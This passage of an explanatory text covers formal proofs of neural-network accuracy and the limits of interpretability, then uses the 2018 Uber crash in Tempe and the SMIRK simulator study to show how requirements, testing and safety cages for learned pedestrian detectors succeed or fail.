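wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₄)).

Here sᵢ is the attention score of the i-th number. The network's score for each possible answer is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, plus a direct contribution from the last number.

Gross and colleagues found that raising a number by 1 raises s by about 1.24, which multiplies the number's weight by about 3.4. The layer then copies what it attends to. Each number raises the score for itself by about 22 more, on average, than it raises the score for any other answer. The order of the numbers and the direct contribution have little effect.

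In the sequence (10, 3, 12, 7), these averages give 12 about 92 per cent of the weight, and its score is about 18 higher than that of 10. The sequence (11, 11, 12, 11) is harder because the three 11s together receive 47 per cent of the weight. This reduces 12's lead over 11 to about 1.5, which the direct contribution could overturn. Copying is also unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

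### From 16.8 million sequences to 87,000 combinations

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

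The next proof relies on the fact that the attention layer computes a weighted average. Let m be the largest number, q the last number and j a wrong answer. If one ignores the small effects of position, which Gross and colleagues bound separately, the network prefers m to j exactly when

Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) · (cⱼ(tᵢ) + dⱼ(q)) < 0.

The term cⱼ(tᵢ) is how much the number tᵢ raises the score of j relative to that of m, and dⱼ(q) is the corresponding amount for the direct contribution. Because each number adds its own term to the sum, replacing both 10 and 3 in (10, 3, 12, 7) with whichever has the larger term cannot make the sum smaller. So if the network is right on both (10, 10, 12, 7) and (3, 3, 12, 7), it is also right on (10, 3, 12, 7).

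The program then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible counts of the third number. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is how many different numbers can appear in a sequence. The proof established an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

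The cubic proof saves more computation as the sequence gets longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, including one group with a vocabulary of 128. With the original vocabulary, the proof gave average bounds of 94.1 per cent for sequences of five numbers, 91.4 for ten and 88.4 for twenty, each in under two minutes.

The bounds are below the true accuracy because the program counts a sequence as wrong if the network fails on any of its simplified versions. For example, if the network fails on (11, 11, 12, 11), the program also counts (11, 3, 12, 11) as wrong, even though the network probably gets it right.

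### Cheaper proofs with looser bounds

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues used the finding that larger numbers receive more attention. If every other number is at least some gap g below the maximum, the program can treat them all as one case and assume the worst values. It counts a sequence as wrong if any number is below the maximum by less than g. A uniform gap of 6 would count 28 per cent of sequences as wrong before the program checked any weights, so the team chose the gap separately for each case.

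The program can also avoid computing the full table of attention scores, which has one entry for each pairing of a last number with another number. The score depends almost entirely on the size of the other number, so a rank-one approximation, which multiplies one value per row by one value per column, captures nearly all of the table. This component is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. The program must then bound the remaining error.

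The table gives averages for the 151 networks, with the counts rounded to powers of two. The unexplained values are those a proof still takes from the network with no explanation of their structure.

| Proof | Growth with vocabulary size v | Operations | Unexplained values | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³ | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Gap below the maximum | v² | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
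| Gap, without the rearrangement described below | v² | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Gap and approximate attention | v² | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Gap, approximate attention and approximate direct contribution | v² | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Gap and approximate attention, with the cheapest error bound | v² | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

The rearrangement corrects a loss of information like the one in interval bounds. Suppose a program must find the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minima gives −10, because f is smallest when y = 0 and g is smallest when y = 10. Moving the part that depends on y from one term to the other before taking the minima removes the error. This change doubled the average bound with almost no extra computation.

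Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the gap method. All of them needed the full table that describes copying, because the team did not understand how the weights produce it.

### Understanding, length and tightness

A brute-force proof treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, which makes 2³⁰ unexplained values. The cubic proof needs only three tables of 64 by 64 values and two small ones for position. Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained values tended to be shorter. This supports the claim that understanding shortens proofs, but most of the evidence comes from moving from brute force to the cubic proof and then to the gap method. The approximations saved nothing measurable with a vocabulary of 64, but they would matter more for a language model, whose vocabulary may contain 50,000 items.

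Explanations that fit a network better also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. The closer a network's attention table was to rank one, the higher its bound tended to be. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41 per cent of the variation in the bound between networks. A typical difference in closeness between two networks corresponded to a modest difference in the bound, about 2.6 percentage points.

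Across different strategies, however, those that use more understanding of the network give looser bounds. Every simplification leaves out something the network computes, so the program has to compute the bound as if the missing part did as much harm as possible.

### Small errors in the worst case

The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest components from each, the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores for consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the noise hardly matters. It is hard to prove this without multiplying the matrices.

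| How the program bounds the noise | Limit | Equivalent in steps between consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them, then bound the differences within rows | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

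If the noise could be as large as 14 steps, the program can rely on attention only when every other number is either equal to the maximum or at least 14 below it. About 40 per cent of sequences meet this condition, which helps explain the bound of 31.6 per cent for the proof that needs the least computation. A limit of 390 steps exceeds the whole range from 0 to 63, so the proved accuracy falls to zero. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true of any network.

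The limits are so loose because they allow for the errors in all four matrices combining in the worst possible way. In the real network the errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that shows this, and they suspect that for many networks none exists.

Multiplying four matrices is feasible even in a large model. But most networks have non-linear layers between the matrices, as Gross explained to Daniel Filan (2025) in the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A proof then has to consider all the ways those layers might interact, and the computation required approaches that of running the model on every input.

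### Other networks and larger models

Researchers have since applied the method to networks with such non-linear layers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine permutations of five objects. It compares two explanations of how they work. A proof based on the first explanation gave bounds near 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The second gave only vacuous bounds. Many of the networks with a bound of zero departed from the first explanation in identifiable ways, so the failed proofs helped to show where that explanation was wrong.

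*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer of one such network by listing its output for every input. The paper objects that such a list compresses nothing, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) extends this reasoning to mechanistic explanations in general and recommends using compact proofs to grade their accuracy and simplicity.

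A person had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them with a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activity of many layers at once as a combination of a few "features". The proof compares the real activity with the crosscoder's description. If εₗ is the limit on the difference at layer l, then

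εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and τₗ is the new error at that layer. With a K of 2 and a τ of 0.1 throughout, the limit would be 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. It appears to be the largest model anyone has applied compact proofs to. The bound for the whole model is vacuous, and only the bounds within individual non-linear layers are informative.

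Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 60 per cent and made its description almost no less accurate. The description was still much worse in deep layers. On a scale where 1 means that substituting the description for the real activity does no harm, it scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

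Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such descriptions remain accurate when someone rewords the input. They used a verifier to bound the difference between individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. The bounds were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so loose bounds were not the only reason for the increase. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place.

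Verification-aware training of one such network reduced the proved limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. The proofs also do not cover the whole model, because verifiers could not follow a set of inputs through all its layers. Ladner and Althoff instead built a separate set for each layer from recorded activity.

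### Arguments about scaling

Gross told Filan that he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to larger proofs. He is optimistic mainly because a network that generalises cannot treat every input as a special case, so there should be far fewer cases than inputs. Even a little understanding of the network can help a lot. The cubic proof needs only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, and it treats everything else as error. He suggests retraining networks to suppress the noise, or arranging their internal features systematically so that a proof can limit how much they interfere with little computation.

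The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work, has published evidence for a more pessimistic view. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC expects that researchers will need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand language models with billions.

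The networks of Gross and colleagues are larger than any in ARC's collection, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to explain. But their task has an unusually simple solution, and proving a bound of 95 per cent does not require fully understanding the network. The evidence so far supports the pessimists about language models, since the only attempt to prove a bound for a whole language model produced nothing useful, but it does not show that better explanations would also fail.

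One compromise is to use proof for the parts with a clear structure and estimate the rest by sampling. Gross considered this promising but had not worked out the details. This approach would avoid the huge worst-case limits but would no longer rule out rare exceptions.

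## The 2018 Tempe crash and a missing requirement

The proofs above cover a network on its own or joined to a simple controller. In a car on a public road, other software decides what to do with the network's output, and a person may have to take over when something goes wrong. Borg and colleagues list the difficulty of making these parts work together under systems engineering.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*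 (2019), the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. It did not try to slow down for her until the last 0.2 seconds.

### From detection to impact

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its class. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the system predicted that they would stay where they were.

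Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, with speeds from the final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
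| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
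| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The tracking history mattered because the system cannot calculate a person's speed from only her latest position. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Two positions recorded half a second apart differ by 0.75 metres, so the system can predict that she will reach the path in four seconds. If it has only the latest position and treats her as stationary, it predicts that she will never reach the path.

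Even when the system in Tempe kept the woman in the same class for a moment and had some history to use, it applied the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane. She was walking across it.

After the preliminary findings came out in May 2018, KJZZ (2018) quoted Raj Rajkumar, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that the software should have predicted the collision earlier. The final timeline shows that the software had the necessary measurements but discarded or misinterpreted them.

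### A second without braking

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

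If the danger remained after one second, the system braked hard only when it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from impact when the system recognised the emergency. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force immediately. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres. The limit on how quickly braking could increase was even more restrictive, because the system needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

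Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have reduced the impact speed modestly, from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph under the original limits. Immediate braking with the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted would have reduced it to a little over 20 mph. These rough estimates ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

The braking software did what its designers had specified, so verifying it against that specification might have found no fault. The specification itself was unsafe, which is the kind of error validation is meant to find.

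### The safeguard Uber switched off

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the advantage therefore came from braking hard at once. Braking also delayed the car's arrival, which gave the woman time to move out of the way.

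Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It rated its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly slower than the car would have been going when the brakes came on. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model at the correct speed with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

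Volvo's braking system could have served as a form of the safety cage that Borg and colleagues recommend. A safety cage can meet stricter safety requirements than the system it guards because it is simpler. The car had Volvo's system installed, but Uber could not run it alongside its own system without changing the radars and the brake control.

### Handing control to the operator

Uber relied mainly on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. But for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

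The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator would have had to notice the danger without help. The design relied on her most during the one second when the system suppressed braking, but the system gave no alert until that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond usefully.

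The test also depended on a human operator to monitor the system, which people do badly. Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. A more reliable system can make this worse, since its operator has fewer reasons to stay alert. The Tempe operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made recording easier, it gave both jobs to a single operator. This let the company run more cars, but it removed the second observer and sometimes required the remaining operator to look at the tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

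Borg and colleagues cite an interview study in which 26 specialists named the hand-off between driver and vehicle as a major challenge. One proposal in their review would alert a human to intervene when a classifier's output is uncertain. In a car travelling at 43 mph, that works only if the alert comes early enough and the person is paying attention.

### The missing requirements

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians near a crosswalk, but not to pedestrians elsewhere. It might still predict from their speed that those pedestrians would cross, provided it consistently classified them as pedestrians.

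It was foreseeable that pedestrians would cross between crosswalks. The brick pattern on the road's central strip looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber's training included motorised dummies that imitated them. The company had recognised the hazard in its instructions to operators but had not written a software requirement to address it.

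A second requirement was missing for objects whose class kept changing. The software had a rule for a single change, which was to ignore the earlier positions, but apparently no rule that treated repeated changes as a reason for caution. A safer requirement could have said:

if an object's recent positions show that it is moving towards the car's path, plan for it to enter that path, whatever its class and however often the class has changed.

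This requirement does not depend on correct classification, because the car must slow down or steer away whether the object moving into its lane is a person, a bicycle or something unidentified.

### Why an accurate detector was not enough

The system detected the woman from 107 metres away at night and tracked her until impact, so it did well by the simplest measure, whether it detects an object at all. It failed to classify her correctly, but an overall accuracy figure might not have revealed the danger. If one object in 1,000 in a test set were a person pushing a bicycle, a classifier that got every such object wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

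Accuracy also does not measure the order in which errors occur. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of camera frames correctly and a tracker needs ten frames in a row with the same label to predict a path. If the errors are independent, all ten frames are correct only about 35 per cent of the time. Another classifier might get every frame right for nine objects in ten and consistently give the tenth the same wrong label. Its accuracy is also 90 per cent, but the tracker never loses an object's history. Engineers who test the two classifiers separately from the tracker would measure the same accuracy for both.

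Verifying the network alone would also have missed the hazard, which arose from how the tracking and planning software used the object's class. Even a proof that the system would always classify the woman as a bicycle would not have made her safe, because the system predicted that bicycles would follow the lane.

A closed-loop verifier could have found the problem only if its model of the road included people who cross between crosswalks. Engineers who left this behaviour out of the design could easily have left it out of the model too. Uber's cars had completed this route about 50,000 times, but that driving did not expose the hazard in time either.

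### Findings, recommendations and changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

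The investigators made six recommendations. They asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate these assessments. At the time, the assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, whereas 62 had permits to test in California alone. The investigators asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company will manage crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. They asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

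None of the recommendations specifies how a developer's software should track objects or when it should brake. The software changes came from Uber, which stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018.

| Feature | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
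| Object whose class changes | Tracking history ignored | Earlier positions still used |
| Emergency braking | Suppressed for one second; hard braking only if it could prevent a collision | Immediate, even if it can only reduce the impact |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | On, after a change to Uber's radar frequency |
| People in the car | One | Two, with a camera that detects inattention |
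| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after removing the delay. That result covers only speeds up to 25 mph, so it does not show whether the original concern about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

### How far deep learning was responsible

One could object that the crash is weak evidence about neural networks. The decisions to ignore the tracking history, suppress braking and switch off Volvo's system were conventional design choices, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash despite them. The NTSB's technical report does not identify which parts of the classification system were neural networks, so the case cannot support a detailed claim about how a particular network failed.

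In *Death By Uber 4*, the consultant Green also objects to naming the operator as the probable cause, because he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable after so many routine trips. The NTSB's discussion of complacency partly supports him. But the operator streamed a television show throughout the trip, which was more than an ordinary lapse of attention, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. Her conduct and Uber's dependence on her could both have been causes.

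Repeated misclassification still set off the chain of errors, and the rest of the software handled it badly. The NTSB says in one passage that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing, so it is unclear whether the misclassification came from poor recognition or from a rule about location.

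Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version of its software. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because Uber had changed classification, tracking and prediction together, the test does not show how much each change contributed. Volvo's simulations and the Thatcham tests suggest that a separate braking system could have prevented the death, or at least made the impact much less severe, without any improvement to Uber's classifier.

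## Requirements for a learned pedestrian detector

Uber's engineers never wrote a requirement for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Such a requirement takes one sentence, but a car can follow it only if a network recognises pedestrians, and defining "recognises pedestrians" in a way that an engineer can test is much harder. Borg (who also led the 2018 review), Henriksson and colleagues attempted this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They published the code, data and safety case. SMIRK is deliberately simple, so a reader can follow each requirement from the hazard behind it to the test that checked it.

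### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians and leaves everything else to the driver. A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software divides each object's distance by its closing speed to get the time to collision. If that time is below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around each likely pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score, which must be at least 0.448. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

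The operational design domain is simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### From hazard to threshold

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is in danger, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe, but the driver can do nothing to prevent it.

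SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This system safety requirement covers both hazards, and the team split it into two requirements for the machine-learning component. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds (the "if" part), and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if" part).

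The second requirement differs in meaning from the phrase it replaces. For example, a shop-window dummy may closely resemble the training data, while a pedestrian in unusual clothes may not. The team had no formal definition of a pedestrian, so it used similarity to examples instead, which affected the tests.

"All valid scenarios" is not testable either, so the team added six performance requirements with numbers:

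1. The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent.
2. It misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
3. It produces at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres.
4. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
5. It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
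6. It processes at least ten images per second.

Most of these numbers come from earlier research. The 93 per cent is from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and the limits on misses and false detections draw on a 2019 paper by Jens Henriksson and others. The four seconds come from an earlier braking system on which the team modelled SMIRK. Borg and colleagues checked the four seconds against braking distances, and they checked the 93 per cent in a feasibility study and system tests. These checks show that the figures are workable, but not that a car with these error rates would be safe enough. Showing that would require a calculation from an acceptable rate of accidents.

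At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which explains the 80-metre figure. Some of the requirements overlap. If errors were independent and the detector missed the pedestrian in 7 per cent of images, about 4 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, so a detector that only just met the first two requirements would fail the fourth. To meet the fourth, it would need a miss rate of no more than about 3.3 per cent.

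### From threshold to data

Because a network learns its behaviour from examples, the team also wrote 20 requirements for the data, under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and from every angle at which the camera can capture an upright pedestrian. The box that marks a pedestrian in the training data must contain the whole figure and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. A table links each data requirement to the performance and robustness requirements it supports.

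The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. For each one, the team scripted 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance. The team also scripted 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which represent objects that SMIRK should not mistake for people.

The team used different human figures for training and testing, so that the detector could not succeed by memorising them. It learned from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the final test used a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. This is a stricter test than dividing the images at random. But the 208,884 test images show only three people, all in the same kind of bright rural scene, so they are much weaker evidence about pedestrians in general than their number suggests.

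The split between training and test data also weakens the claim that the data are balanced. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the pedestrian data, close to their 12 per cent share of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden. However, the only child in the catalogue is in the final test, so the training data contain no children.

### Results on the final test

Engineers who had not helped to build the detector led the final test. A detection counted as correct if the predicted box A and the true box B overlapped enough:

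area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B) ≥ 0.5.

The table gives the detector's results on the first four requirements with and without SMIRK's safety cage, the network that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
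| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% (3% in the test) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two were easy to meet. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

The accuracy figure is lower than the share of pedestrians the detector found because the team divided the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3 per cent. Of the images that contained a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector alone got 99.9 per cent right.

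Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but it is doubtful that it met the fourth. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, while the test allowed 3 per cent. With the safety cage, 2.3 per cent of sequences contained two or more misses, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting the requirement as written.

False detections are also hard to interpret. A box that overlaps the true one too little counts as false, even if the car should brake. Children far from the camera caused about half of the detector's false detections for this reason, and pyramids caused most of the rest. The false detection rate also depends on the mix of images, since adding pictures of empty road would lower it without changing the detector.

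The team examined several subsets of the data separately, to check that a good average did not hide poor results on any one of them. The table shows the share of pedestrian images with a correct detection.

| Slice | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Partly outside the picture | 84.0% | 78.1% |
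| Woman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The lower figure for the child comes almost entirely from distances beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply and a child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the detector with the cage found the child in 99.4 per cent of images.

The detector performed worst on the slice of pedestrians at the edge of the image. They appear in only 0.5 per cent of the images, so they hardly affect average performance, but an emergency braking system has to quickly detect a person who has just stepped into view. The slice does not include people hidden behind parked cars, because the operational design domain has no other cars.

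### What the safety cage rejected

SMIRK's safety cage is an autoencoder, the type of network behind one of the taxiing monitors described earlier. It compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared error of the reconstruction is too large:

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² > 0.004,

where x is the image and x̂ the reconstruction. The team first applied the test to the whole camera image, but the road and fields swamped the differences between a person and a cone. It obtained better results by using only the detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The cage was still unreliable at close range, so it is inactive within 10 metres.

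The detector fails the third requirement without the cage. With the cage, SMIRK rejected every geometric shape, but the cage also rejected some pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927, and the construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the increase, according to the published counts. All the pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close images should show him. That would mean SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of the images taken within 50 metres, which is above the 7 per cent limit for pedestrians as a whole. SMIRK must also meet a separate robustness requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

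The cage met its requirement, because the worker differed from the three people in the training data. More varied training data would probably reduce the problem, though some non-pedestrians might then also resemble the training data.

A rejection is also more dangerous here than in the taxiing system described earlier, where the aircraft could stop whenever its camera images looked unfamiliar. When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK does nothing and relies on the driver. It cannot brake as a fallback, because unnecessary braking is the hazard the cage is meant to prevent. Once the cage has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can prevent SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian at all.

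### Tests of the complete system

The system tests ran the detector, cage, radar and brakes together in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 that together covered every pair of values, a standard way to shorten a test plan. It added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

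SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed by the time it hit her. This counted as a pass because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

Four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. The system tests therefore did not reveal the weakness that the image counts show. The tests also did not penalise braking too early. In 20 of the 25 scenarios, the car never came within 12 metres of the pedestrian, and some drivers would regard full braking at that distance as a false alarm.

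SMIRK's results come from a simulator and a minimal operational design domain, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle. They have not analysed how much of the safety case would carry over to one, but they expect the requirements to transfer fairly well and data management and deployment to change most. In the simulator, all pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes shared one simple signature, so more realistic radar might have changed the system results. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks.

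The simulator particularly limits the negative examples because it contains only the objects someone adds, whereas a real road has many things that are not pedestrians. The team had to include cylinders in the training data before the detector could distinguish people from shapes. How to specify the negative examples in simulated data remains an open question.

### Why nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

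In the simulator, "pedestrian" has an exact meaning because the program records which pixels belong to one of the eight figures. A camera on a real road provides no such record, so an exact definition would need a condition on pixel values that holds for every image of a pedestrian, in any clothes, pose and light, and for no other image. If engineers could write that condition, they would have little need for a network, because they could use the condition itself to detect pedestrians.

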